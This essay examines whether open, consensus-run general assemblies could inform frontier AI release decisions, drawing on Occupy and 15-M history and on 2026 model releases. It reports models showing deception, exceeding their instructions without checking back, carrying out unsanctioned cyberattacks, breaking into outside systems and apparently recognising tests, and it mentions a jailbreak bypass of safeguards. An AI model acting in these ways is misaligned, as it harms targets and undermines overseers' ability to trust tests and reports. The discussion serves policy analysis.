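# General assemblies run by consensus as a source of public input into frontier AI release decisions

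## General assemblies, citizens' assemblies and the release of AI models

A general assembly is an open meeting in which anyone who attends may speak and share in the decision, usually by consensus and without elected representatives. To reach consensus, participants rework a proposal until nobody objects strongly enough to stop it. The form became widely known in 2011, when protesters camped in city squares and ran their camps this way. The protests began in Spain with the 15-M movement, named after its starting date of 15 May. Occupy Wall Street followed in September, holding evening assemblies in Zuccotti Park, a privately owned square in New York's financial district. The principle behind these assemblies, organising without leaders or representatives who decide for others, is called horizontalism.

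A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A release decision is the choice of whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make such a model available, or whether to withdraw it. A developer can offer a model to a few trusted customers, sell access to everybody through its own servers, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it run), after which nobody can recall the model. At present the developer's executives mostly decide, under the company's own safety policies and based on tests by its staff and some invited outsiders. Governments have begun to intervene in some releases, but the general public has no regular part in the decision.

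No general assembly run by consensus is known to have decided the release of a frontier AI model, and no developer or government is known to have asked one to. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether open assemblies could provide public input into release decisions. Anyone judging the idea has to reason from related cases, such as protest assemblies, the engineers who settle internet standards without voting, and the panels of ordinary people that have deliberated on AI.

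### An evening in Zuccotti Park

In *A night in the park*, the labour historian Jeremy Brecher (2011) described the New York City General Assembly of 12 October 2011 from start to finish. The work began at four in the afternoon, when 25 to 30 people from the facilitation working group crowded into a room near the park. Facilitators run a meeting's procedure without deciding its substance. The group discussed whether each proposal was fit for the assembly and how its proposer could best present it, and Brecher heard almost no argument about the proposals' merits. One young man wanted purple as the movement's official colour, and the facilitators postponed his proposal to the next day.

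Proposals were supposed to come from working groups, small teams that handled areas such as food, media, sanitation and money. An archived flyer, the Occupy Wall Street General Assembly's *Handout for making a proposal to the General Assembly*, lists six steps: develop the proposal, seek relevant input, submit the proposal to the facilitators, wait through a review period, confirm a place on the agenda, and present it. The organisers later required people to post proposals online 48 hours ahead, according to a chapter of *Occupying Wall Street* (2011) excerpted in Nonprofit Quarterly.

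The assembly met at seven. Facilitators spent the first half-hour explaining the rules to newcomers, according to student reporters at CUNY Journalism. Amplified sound was not allowed in the park, so the crowd used the "people's mic". A speaker called out a few words, those nearby repeated them in unison, and a second and sometimes a third ring of people repeated them for those further back. Brecher found the repetition surprisingly accurate but estimated that it made everything take two or three times as long.

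The assembly then turned to the agenda, which included proposals, reports from working groups and announcements. That night the media group asked for $25,000 to buy computers and video equipment for its round-the-clock broadcast. The facilitators first took only clarifying questions. People asked whether the group could do it more cheaply, whether the equipment would work in time for Saturday's day of action, what would happen if somebody stole it, and how much money the movement had in total. The proposer and others answered each question in detail.

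When there were no more questions, the facilitators closed the list of speakers, which they called the "stack", and opened a new one for concerns. One man said that any spending had to go through the finance group and that he would block the proposal if it had not. A member of that group replied that it had approved the money, which resolved the objection. When a concern is about the content of a proposal, the usual remedy is a "friendly amendment", a change meant to make the proposal one the objector can support. The facilitator then rereads the amended text. At any point the facilitator can also call for a "temperature check", a non-binding straw poll in which everybody shows by hand signal how they feel at that moment.

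| Gesture | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hands up, fingers wriggling upward ("twinkling") | I like this |
| Fingers wriggling straight ahead | I am undecided |
| Fingers wriggling downward | I do not like this |
| One raised index finger | I have a relevant fact |
| Hand curled into a C | I need something clarified |
| Triangle of thumbs and index fingers | The meeting is off its procedure or topic |
| Hands rolling over each other | Please finish |
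| Arms crossed over the chest | I block |

Finally, the facilitator tests for consensus. According to *Occupy!*, a pamphlet from the third week of the occupation, the facilitator asks who agrees, then who stands aside, then who blocks. People who stand aside disagree with the proposal but don't stop it. The pamphlet lists three reasons for doing so: they see no need for the proposal, they think it is a mistake they can live with, or they cannot take part themselves but will not hinder others. A block is a veto, meant for objections of principle. On 12 October the facilitator saw no blocks and declared consensus, to cheers and what Brecher called "twinklings of relief".

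The anthropologist David Graeber wrote in *Some Remarks on Consensus* (2013) that the organisers agreed at their first meeting, on 2 August 2011, that a two-thirds vote could settle a matter if a block stood. Consensus with a fallback of this kind is called modified consensus. Brecher had heard instead that a tenth of those present could block, and in two days he never saw anyone carry a block through. After the assembly finished its business, it held an open "soapbox", which could run late into the night before a shrinking audience.

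Two further rules dealt with power inside the meeting. Nobody could facilitate two assemblies in a row. Because most speakers in the early meetings were white men, the keeper of the speakers' list gave preference to women, people of colour and others who are usually heard less, a practice called the progressive stack. The assemblies were therefore more structured than the common picture of a formless crowd. Brecher had seen the last years of Students for a Democratic Society, the American student movement of the 1960s, when crowds shouted down people who appealed to the rules. By contrast, he found Occupy's rules explicit and its participants careful to follow them.

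### From Quaker meetings to the squares

For over three hundred years, the Quakers, a Christian body formally called the Religious Society of Friends, have made decisions without voting. Quakers in Britain's *General counsel on church affairs* describes a business meeting as an act of worship in which members speak, listen and wait in silence. When the meeting seems to be moving towards unity, a clerk drafts a minute recording the sense of the meeting and offers it for acceptance. The meeting, not the clerk, decides whether the draft is right. Members who still disagree should, according to the counsel, be reluctant to hold up a minute that the general body feels is right. Friends distinguish this process from secular consensus because they expect patient listening to show them God's will.

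American protest groups used consensus long before they had a formal procedure for it. *Why Consensus?* (Polletta and Hoban, 2016) traces the practice through the radical pacifists of the 1940s and the student movement of the 1960s. The pacifists were small circles of like-minded people who were mainly trying to survive a hostile decade, while the student movement hoped its way of deciding would spread. The feminist writer Jo Freeman famously criticized the looseness of the later period, arguing that informal cliques rule groups that have no formal structure and that nobody can hold those cliques to account.

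The formal version of consensus answers that criticism. Kauffman (2015), in *The Theology of Consensus*, dates its arrival to the summer of 1976, when two staff members of a Quaker peace organisation suggested it, without the religion, to the Clamshell Alliance, a group campaigning against a planned nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The method spread quickly among groups committed to direct action, and some activists called it "feminist process". Accounts differ on which group came first. Andrew Cornell credits Movement for a New Society, a network of feminist and radical pacifist collectives that lasted from 1971 to 1988, with popularising consensus and with introducing American radicals to the spokescouncil, a meeting of one spokesperson from each small group. Graeber holds that feminists took up consensus in the early 1970s in response to macho leadership, and that anarchists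 learned it from them. He also says that village and indigenous communities on several continents made decisions this way long before any of these groups.

*Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey, 1986) reports that the Clamshell Alliance won national recognition in 1977 for making decisions by consensus during a two-week incarceration after an attempted occupation of the Seabrook site, and that sharp internal disagreements followed over the next few years. Polletta and Hoban, citing Downey, say that the Alliance reached consensus with more than a thousand people taking part. According to Kauffman, however, the spokescouncil at the site spent nearly all its time on minor issues until the order came to leave. The accounts may well describe different days, and people detained for two weeks have more time to talk things through than people waiting for the police.

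Veterans of the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle carried the techniques into the movements of 2011. The New York organizers took the new step of trying them in a mass meeting open to anybody. In *Enacting the Impossible (On Consensus Decision Making)*, published by Common Dreams, Graeber recalled about a dozen people sitting in a circle and choosing consensus as "a wild gamble", since as far as they knew it had worked in spokescouncils but never in mass assemblies. He believed that even the Spanish and Greek assemblies had not tried it. He was probably mistaken about Spain, because the *Occupy!* pamphlet describes a Madrid camp that grew from hundreds to 25,000 and still worked by consensus. Choosing consensus in New York was still a gamble, because the assembly in Zuccotti Park consisted of whoever came that night, whereas Quakers share a faith and a membership,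 and the Clamshell Alliance built its large actions from small groups whose members already worked together. An open assembly on an AI model would start from the same position as the one in Zuccotti Park.

### Equal say, and nobody compelled

Graeber thought that both supporters and critics of consensus paid too much attention to its rules. He reduced it to two principles: everyone should have an equal say, and nobody should have to do anything they really do not want to do. In his view, any procedure that follows both principles is a form of consensus.

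Graeber's argument for the second principle is about enforcement. Suppose fifty strangers gather in a square to stop a city from demolishing a landmark, and they vote thirty to twenty to lie down in front of the bulldozers. The twenty have no reason to lie down, because they never agreed to obey the majority and nobody can make them. Unions can use majority votes because people who join a union accept its rules. Graeber concluded that a group with no membership and no means of coercion has to use some kind of consensus.

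This is a good argument for a protest camp, but it transfers badly to an AI release because it assumes that the people in the meeting must carry out the decision. If an assembly recommended releasing a model by sixty votes to forty, the forty would not have to do anything, because the developer would release it. One could extend the principle to say that nobody should have to bear a risk they have not accepted. It would then cover everyone the model might harm, but almost none of them would be in the room, and no meeting could collect their consent. The principle of equal say transfers better, at least among those who attend.

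Marina Sitrin took part in the New York assembly and had earlier collected testimony from a similar movement in Argentina. In *Horizontalism as a strategy*, she told Havana Times that people in the new movements feel that nobody represents them and want to decide for themselves: "we don't want any 'better' representation".

Polletta (2013), in *Consensual decision-making*, also notes a practical reason to use consensus. Organisers of civil disobedience relied on it because people follow through on plans they have helped to make. Brecher saw something similar in the park, where nearly everyone seemed to feel heard, almost all supported the decisions, and no angry minority was ready to walk out. He added that real factions might have changed that.

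Kauffman, who has followed these movements for longer, is much harsher. She grants that consensus often works well in small groups, but argues that in large ones it favours cranks and people with unlimited time. She cites the anti-apartheid campaign at Berkeley in the 1980s, where a multiracial student group found meetings of four and eight hours undemocratic, asked for a representative method and was refused. Neither account is conclusive, because Kauffman's essay is a polemic and Brecher's two days fell in the movement's best weeks. But Kauffman also writes that consensus works poorly when people have competing interests and not just different opinions. This bears directly on AI, where a developer may need revenue, a business may want the tool and a worker may expect to lose a job to it. More discussion may clarify their conflict without removing it. Polletta reports that many organisations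 have handled this problem by switching to a majority or supermajority vote when discussion fails.

### How a citizens' assembly differs

Most proposals for public deliberation on AI favour citizens' assemblies rather than general assemblies. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to match the population, who hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018, which considered abortion law among other subjects, had 99 such members and a judge as chair.

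Admission is the most visible difference. Anyone can attend a general assembly, so the people who come are those who have heard about it, care about the subject and have a free evening. Organisers of a citizens' assembly typically send invitations at random, then draw from those who accept, balancing the group by traits such as age, sex and region. This brings in people who would never have come on their own, but it excludes everyone who isn't selected, however strongly the decision affects them. Sitrin rejected this kind of "better" representation.

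Members of a citizens' assembly prepare together, usually over several days or weekends, by reading briefing papers and questioning experts and advocates. A general assembly leaves most preparation to its working groups, and many of the people who decide on a proposal first hear of it that evening. A citizens' assembly usually ends with a vote, often by secret ballot, so one determined member cannot block a decision.

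General assemblies also differ from citizens' assemblies in who acts on their conclusions. The general assembly in Zuccotti Park made decisions about its own money and conduct, and the people present carried them out. A citizens' assembly gives recommendations to a government or other sponsor, which may ignore them. An open assembly on a frontier model would also be limited to recommendations unless the developer had committed in advance to follow the result or a law required it to. The assembly would still have to meet the demanding standard of consensus, but without the direct control over action that justified that standard.

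### Size, urgency and technical difficulty

Size was already a problem for the assemblies of 2011. Graeber himself says that groups of more than 20 or 30 people now rarely use absolute consensus, which has no fallback vote. Brecher watched several hundred people manage modified consensus, which has one, but he thought this was close to the limit and found it hard to imagine thousands doing it, even with loudspeakers. Thousands did attend on some evenings, and an archivist's description of Butler's *Consensus decision making flowchart*, a diagram that organisers handed out in the park, questions whether crowds of that size reached real consensus when they relied on a people's mic that was sometimes unclear. A widely used AI model affects hundreds of millions of people in many countries. Any assembly would include only a tiny fraction of them, and linking many assemblies together would bring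 back the delegates that horizontalists set out to avoid.

General assemblies can act faster in an emergency than their reputation suggests. On the morning of 13 October 2011, the park's owner announced that it would clear the square for cleaning the next day. An emergency assembly met soon after noon. It approved $3,000 for mops and power washers so that the occupiers could clean the park themselves, heard a plan to link arms around the perimeter, and authorised conversations with the police but no offers to them. The owner and the mayor then backed down. Brecher credits the assembly's strategy but allows that unseen pressures may also have contributed. However, the participants were already in the park, agreed on what they wanted, knew the deadline and could act that afternoon. For an AI model, the corresponding period is the pre-release window, between the model being ready for outside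 testing and its planned release. The developer sets its length, and outsiders may not know that it has begun. A handwritten note on the New York handout allowed emergency proposals only for an external deadline "not previously knowable", a condition that many model releases would meet.

The experience of 2011 helps least with technical questions. The assembly mostly dealt with mops, drumming and cameras, which anyone in the park could judge, and even then it ran short of information. The CUNY reporters watched it spend half an hour on a $600 request for security at an art show. Somebody asked what share of the budget that was, and the proposer, who was not from the finance group, did not know. On 12 October a member of that group was in the crowd and could answer. A release decision depends on more difficult questions, such as how much a model helps someone attempting a cyberattack, how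 well its safeguards hold under pressure, and whether the tests would have caught a failure. The people best able to answer are usually the developer's own staff, who have a stake in the outcome and may not be free to share everything they know. Most of the people at a given meeting in New York did not come to the next one, so an assembly run the same way would also have to explain the evidence again each time it met.

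## Choosing a release question an assembly can answer

An assembly cannot start without a proposal, and the proposal's wording determines much of what follows. "Should this company release this model?" would probably have failed the facilitators' afternoon check in Zuccotti Park. It contains at least five questions, and an assembly could reasonably take on some of them and not others.

### The parts of a release decision

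| Part | Knowledge it needs | How long it can wait | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable | What people value, who would gain and who would bear the harm | Months, since it does not depend on one model | Developers, within the law |
| Whether this model stays within that limit | Test results and the skill to interpret them | Days or weeks before release | The developer, with government and other invited testers |
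| Who gets access | Who needs the model and who might misuse it | Weeks, if access starts narrow and widens | The developer, sometimes together with a government |
| Which safeguards apply | What engineers can build and how much inconvenience users will accept | Weeks before release, days once a flaw is known | The developer |
| When to withdraw the model | Evidence of failure, and how many people depend on the model | Months for the rule, hours for the act | The developer, or a government with legal power over it |

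Setting the acceptable level of risk comes closest to a pure value judgement. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in one incident. No engineer can show that the threshold should be 50 deaths rather than 10 or 500. The definition also covers only severity, so to turn it into a limit, someone must decide what probability of such an incident is acceptable, and over what period. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's other main policy, the Preparedness Framework, may define catastrophic risk differently, so even a single developer can use more than one threshold.

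Checking a particular model against the line requires technical testing. For example, the top level of cyber risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is "Critical". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets when given only a general goal. Testing for this takes skilled security researchers and access to the unreleased model. The US government's equivalent test is classified, so an open meeting could not examine it.

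The question of who gets access to a model is more open to lay judgement than it first appears. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, turned one underlying model into two products. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) describes a similar, later decision by Google, which released Gemini 4 Neon generally but kept a more restricted route for the cyber version. Choosing who gets restricted access involves fairness as well as security vetting. A rural hospital may need a strong defensive tool as badly as a large bank does, and the people who depend on that hospital are well placed to explain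 why.

Safeguards mix engineering and values more thoroughly. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, because a wide margin makes it harder for an attacker to get a dangerous request through. Engineers can measure what a given margin blocks, but they have no special authority on how many programmers should put up with interruptions to stop one attacker. The programmers know more than the engineers about how disruptive the interruptions are.

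Withdrawing a model involves a rule, which people can discuss for months, and an act, which may have to happen the same evening. Developers can't recall weights once they are published, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed when the company postponed an open-weight model in 2025, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). For models on a developer's own servers, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, but somebody would still have to decide when to use it.

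### Release decisions from June to November 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using the classified cyber test. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before general release. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order rules out mandatory licensing and provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, so people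 outside the company and the government may never learn that the 30 days have started.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, it received an export control directive ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated the same day, Anthropic objected that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the directive. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls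 on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nineteen days after the public lost access.

OpenAI made its main decisions itself, over several weeks. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a coming model called Astra, and it slowed the release to allow more testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, the company confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI also made some decisions before the release stage. After its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, it paused certain training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer, restarting one on 28 August. A question about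 release alone would miss risks of this kind, because a model can do damage while it is still inside the company.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Outsiders learned of the decision only after it had been made. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the explanation given by Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

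Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved fastest, launching Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Neon was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It scored 61 on that firm's general ability index, one point more than Google's earlier Gemini 4 Carbon, and cost about 17 percent less per task. It ranked below GPT-6.2 Astra on the same index, so OpenAI had already produced a successor to the version it shelved seven weeks earlier.

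An assembly that wanted to judge every Google model that autumn would have had to meet, learn about a model and reach agreement about every two weeks, and it would have used one of those rounds on a one-point gain. But it isn't safe to exempt every minor release from review, since the model OpenAI held back, GPT-6.1 Astra, was a minor version by its number. Either someone who can see the test results has to choose which releases deserve public discussion, or the assembly has to take a question whose answer will hold for many models. The second option seems much more practical, and it also avoids letting the developer decide when the public is consulted.

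### Four tasks for an assembly

People who propose assemblies on AI often have several jobs in mind at once. An assembly might state what a society values and how much risk it will accept, diagnose a technical incident, choose the response to an emergency, or review afterwards whether an institution acted properly. In a case that developed in 2026 around citizens' assemblies, the assemblies handle the questions of values and the later review, have a limited role in emergencies, and do not diagnose incidents.

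The case for giving an assembly questions about values is that no expert can claim the answer, and that slow, careful discussion improves it. The usual precedent is France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a national target for cutting emissions into concrete policies and argued about which burdens were fair. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang call for a citizens' assembly, drawn to reflect humanity's diversity, on how fast the whole field should move. Part of their reasoning is that companies and governments might all prefer a slower race but fear that rivals will not hold back. Outside evaluators could check on them, but if developers engage the evaluators and also write the risk thresholds, a rival has little reason to believe the verdict. Landemore and Tang therefore look for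 a witness that all sides can trust. Their argument supports having someone other than the developers set the thresholds, but it does not show that a rival government would trust an assembly.

Assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing an incident, because the answer is needed quickly, the work calls for narrow expertise, and the facts may be dangerous to spread. All of this was true of the June case. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. To judge how serious this was, somebody had to repeat the method and try the same tasks on other models. An open meeting could not have done that, and reading the method out over a people's mic would have taught it to the crowd. Most ordinary people could, however, follow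 a clear account of what the testers found.

In an emergency, officials have to act before anybody can consult the public, but they should not be free to do whatever they like. The usual compromise is for an assembly to set limits on emergency action beforehand. Occupy's emergency meeting about the cleaning of the park is only a partial counterexample to the idea that the public can't be consulted in time, because no one except Anthropic's staff could turn off Fable 5 on 12 June.

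Review has no such deadline, and it requires judgements that people make in ordinary life, such as whether somebody owned up promptly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that OpenAI apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. People can judge that delay without knowing much computer science. An assembly could also review the government. In its June complaint, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. An assembly would struggle to review the directive against that standard if the government withheld the text.

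This carries over from citizens' assemblies to general assemblies best for questions about values, because an open meeting can hear a wide range of people in one evening. Diagnosis gets even harder when the people attending keep changing. Review takes more preparation than one evening allows, so an open meeting could probably manage a review only if the main facts were few and not seriously disputed.

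### When experts dispute the risk

The division of labour works only if an assembly can set the limit and experts can then measure the model against it. This works for a bridge, where engineers largely agree on how to calculate a load, but it is much less clear that it works for a frontier model.

Suppose an assembly accepts at most a 10 in 10,000 chance per year that a model will cause an incident killing more than 50 people. One team of testers estimates the chance for a new model at 2 in 10,000, and another estimates it at 16 in 10,000. A developer that averages the estimates gets 9 in 10,000 and releases the model, while a developer that uses the higher estimate holds it back. The decision depends on how the developer handles disagreement between testers, which the assembly never discussed.

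That rule is largely a matter of values too. How sure one should be before calling a model safe depends on which mistake would be worse, releasing a dangerous model or withholding a useful one. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August shows a developer making this choice. The company tightened security and slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra was critical, though it had not established that it was. Another company could have treated the same results as permission to go ahead. So an assembly's answer has to cover doubtful cases as well as clear ones if it is to matter, and there seems to be no technical reason why it could not.

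The June dispute shows that values affect the measurement itself. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all of them could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable 5. The company concluded that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. This is persuasive if a model should be judged by what it adds to the tools already available. But a model could also be judged by everything it enables, in which case the weakness of other companies' safeguards is no defence. If every developer is judged only by what it adds, each can point to the others while overall risk rises. Which measure to use is a policy question that an assembly could discuss, and the choice changes what testers have to measure.

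Anthropic also acknowledged that the industry has no agreed way to grade a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, using four criteria: how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily somebody could find it. Experts can score a technique on each criterion, but to combine the scores into one grade, somebody must decide whether a narrow technique that anyone can find online is worse than a broad one that only specialists could discover. That decision depends partly on whose safety comes first.

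Even an agreed scale would not end all disputes. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the same department had sent the directive. Anthropic has an interest in this account, and the government may have had reasons it did not share. Still, the account suggests that a favourable test does not by itself determine what officials will do.

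Disputes about a model's behaviour are harder still, because test results may be misleading. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson adds that the model often appeared to know it was in a simulation. This could mean that the model may behave better when someone is really at risk, but it could as easily mean that good results are weaker evidence, because the model may have been behaving well for the testers. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the attacks concerning, partly because the model also attacked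 targets it had described as real. Nobody could honestly turn this evidence into a figure like 2 or 16 in 10,000.

Values and facts can therefore be separated only in part. An assembly can still decide something useful if the question specifies what should happen when experts disagree and describes the danger in terms that testers can observe. An assembly that answers only "how much risk is acceptable?" leaves most of the decision to whoever estimates the risk, which at present is usually the developer.

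### Two sample questions

Here is a question that a general assembly could answer:

*While qualified testers disagree about whether a new model would help an unskilled person carry out a serious cyberattack, who, if anyone, should have access to it?*

People can discuss this question without seeing confidential test results or waiting for a particular model. They need to know roughly what such an attack could do to a hospital or a power company, what defenders gain from early access, and what everybody else loses by waiting. Nurses, programmers and small business owners can speak about these things from experience. The question also suits consensus better than a yes-or-no question would, because participants can rework the answer. Somebody who objects to a complete ban might accept access for defenders, and somebody worried about favouritism might accept that if the list includes small hospitals.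 A developer could apply the result to many releases.

The word "qualified" is a weak point. A competitor could keep a rival's model off the market by hiring testers to disagree, so someone outside the industry would have to decide whose disagreement counts. The assembly would also need to know beforehand what happens if it reaches no agreement, since the developer might take the lack of an answer as consent.

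A general assembly could not usefully answer this one:

*Does the bypass that Amazon's researchers found make Claude Fable 5 dangerous enough to switch off tonight?*

Nobody in a public square could have known the answer to the first half of the question on the evening of 12 June, because the government had not published its reasons and Anthropic had not yet released its comparison with other models. That answer does not depend on what the people present want, so they could reach full consensus and still be wrong. With "tonight" in the question, they have no time to find out. The question also presents a value judgement as a technical matter, because "dangerous enough" assumes a threshold that the assembly has not set.

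The two are connected, though. If an assembly had decided in May that disputed models should go only to trusted defenders, officials would still have had to investigate the bypass themselves, but they would have had a public answer about what to do in the meantime. Under that policy, the organisations using Mythos 5 to protect their systems would have kept it. Instead, they all lost it on 12 June, and the first got it back two weeks later.

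## Deciding who takes part

Nurses, programmers and small business owners could all help decide who should have access to a disputed model, but a general assembly cannot ensure that any of them attend. The organisers of a citizens' assembly can recruit them. Both methods still leave out almost everyone, for different reasons.

### Who came in 2011

*Changing the Subject* (Milkman, Luce and Lewis, 2014) reports a survey of 729 people at a rally and march in Manhattan on 1 May 2012, about six months after the police cleared Zuccotti Park. Ninety-seven percent called themselves supporters of Occupy, and 64 percent had attended a general assembly. The respondents differed a good deal from the city's population.

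| | People surveyed | New York City residents |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year degree or higher | 76% | 34% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 62% | 33% |
| Born in the United States | 80% | 63% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 36% | 24% |
| Under 30 | 37% | 28% |
| Men | 55% | 48% |
| Union members, among those in the labour force | 32% | 22% |

The degree figures exclude current students and residents under 25. The people most active in the movement were even less typical, at 67 percent white and 84 percent American-born. Fewer than 1 percent of the eligible voters were Republicans.

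The researchers surveyed people at a rally co-sponsored by unions, who may have differed from those who took part in assemblies. Stephanie Luce, one of the three researchers, said in The Nation's *Co-Author of New Occupy Study* that professional people are "the people who can come to that kind of rally at four o'clock". The team had also wanted to survey the camp, but its grant arrived after the eviction. The Society Pages reproduced results from another survey, in which 81 percent of the 5,006 respondents were white and 61 percent were men. Those respondents were visitors to Occupy's website who chose to take part, so the survey is weak evidence on its own, but the two surveys have different flaws and found a similar skew.

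Free time explains part of the pattern. Sociologists use the term "biographical availability" for having few enough work and home duties to become an activist. A third of the most active respondents worked less than 35 hours a week. Suresh Naidu, an economist who took part, told Milkman and her colleagues that many participants were privileged enough to have time for the movement that other working people lacked. A nurse on night shifts would have had trouble attending a seven o'clock assembly even if she fully agreed with it.

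Who attends a meeting also affects what people discuss there. According to HuffPost's *Occupy Wall Street Actually Not At All Representative Of The 99 Percent*, 19 percent of the most active participants named student debt among their reasons for joining, while 5.4 percent named racism. People at an open meeting on a new model might likewise spend the evening discussing interruptions to programmers' work, simply because programmers came.

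For *15M Revisited*, Likki (2012) surveyed 230 people in Madrid who had taken part in 15-M, 90 percent of whom had attended an assembly. The group was more mixed than the newspapers' picture of angry students. The average age was 33, with 15 percent aged 50 or older, and about half had paid work. But two thirds had been to university, and the average political position was 1.67 on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right).

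The Spanish public was much closer to the movement than that number suggests. *Cómo funcionaba y por qué dejó de funcionar el 15M* (Herranz, López Carrasco and Muñoz-Reja, 2020) cites newspaper polls from the summer of 2011 in which about two thirds of Spaniards supported the protest. Green Left's *Spain* (2011) reports another poll in which 47 percent of people who voted for the conservative Popular Party backed the movement's demands. An unrepresentative meeting can therefore arrive at something that most people accept, but nobody could have known this without a poll.

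Neither Milkman and her colleagues nor Likki asked how often people attended, so their figures can't show how much the crowd changed from one night to the next. However, Sandy Nurse, an Occupy organiser, recalled in an interview that the first meetings were very white and heavily male and that this "started to change very quickly". In Spain, attendance fell. Green Left blamed the rule of full consensus, which let small minorities hold up decisions that nearly everyone wanted, and quoted an activist's complaint that people "come in, vote and then go home". Herranz and his co-authors, who belonged to 15-M's own analysis group, date the visible drop to June 2011, when the Madrid camp packed up and its work moved to the neighbourhoods. From their interviews, they also report an early rift between experienced activists and people new to protest. An assembly that met five times on one release question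 might therefore have a somewhat different membership each time, with the most experienced and least busy people attending every meeting.

### Filling the room

Most of the people in these surveys came of their own accord, but organisations can also send people. At the 2012 rally, 53 percent of the union members said their union had encouraged them to attend. That was not improper, but an AI release gives several groups a reason to encourage their own members to attend an assembly.

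A developer's employees have jobs and often shares at stake. They would not necessarily all take the same side, since Landemore and Tang count more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who have asked Washington to support an international slowdown. Campaigners already turn out in person, as they did to protest outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco in September 2026. Users are the largest group. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. A company that put a notice in its app for everyone living near the meeting place would reach more people than any leaflet could, and it could word the notice as it liked.

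A group that packs a consensus-run meeting with its supporters needs far fewer people to block a decision than to pass one. Suppose that 150 people come with open minds, and that a two-thirds vote decides when consensus fails. The group would have to bring 300 people to pass its own proposal against all 150, but only 76 to block a decision they all support, because the 150 would then make up slightly less than two thirds of the meeting. Without a fallback vote, one person could block it.

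Who gains from this depends on what happens if the assembly fails to agree. If the developer will release the model unless the assembly objects, a few dozen of its employees can secure the release by preventing agreement. If the release needs the assembly's approval, the same number of campaigners can delay it for as long as they keep attending. Organisers would have to settle this default before anyone knew who was going to attend, because otherwise people would argue for whichever default favoured the outcome they wanted for the model.

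Polls can help show whether a meeting has been packed. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55 to 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. If almost everybody at an American meeting held that view, or almost nobody did, the meeting may have been packed. This check is rough, because a person can want the whole field to slow down and still want a particular model released.

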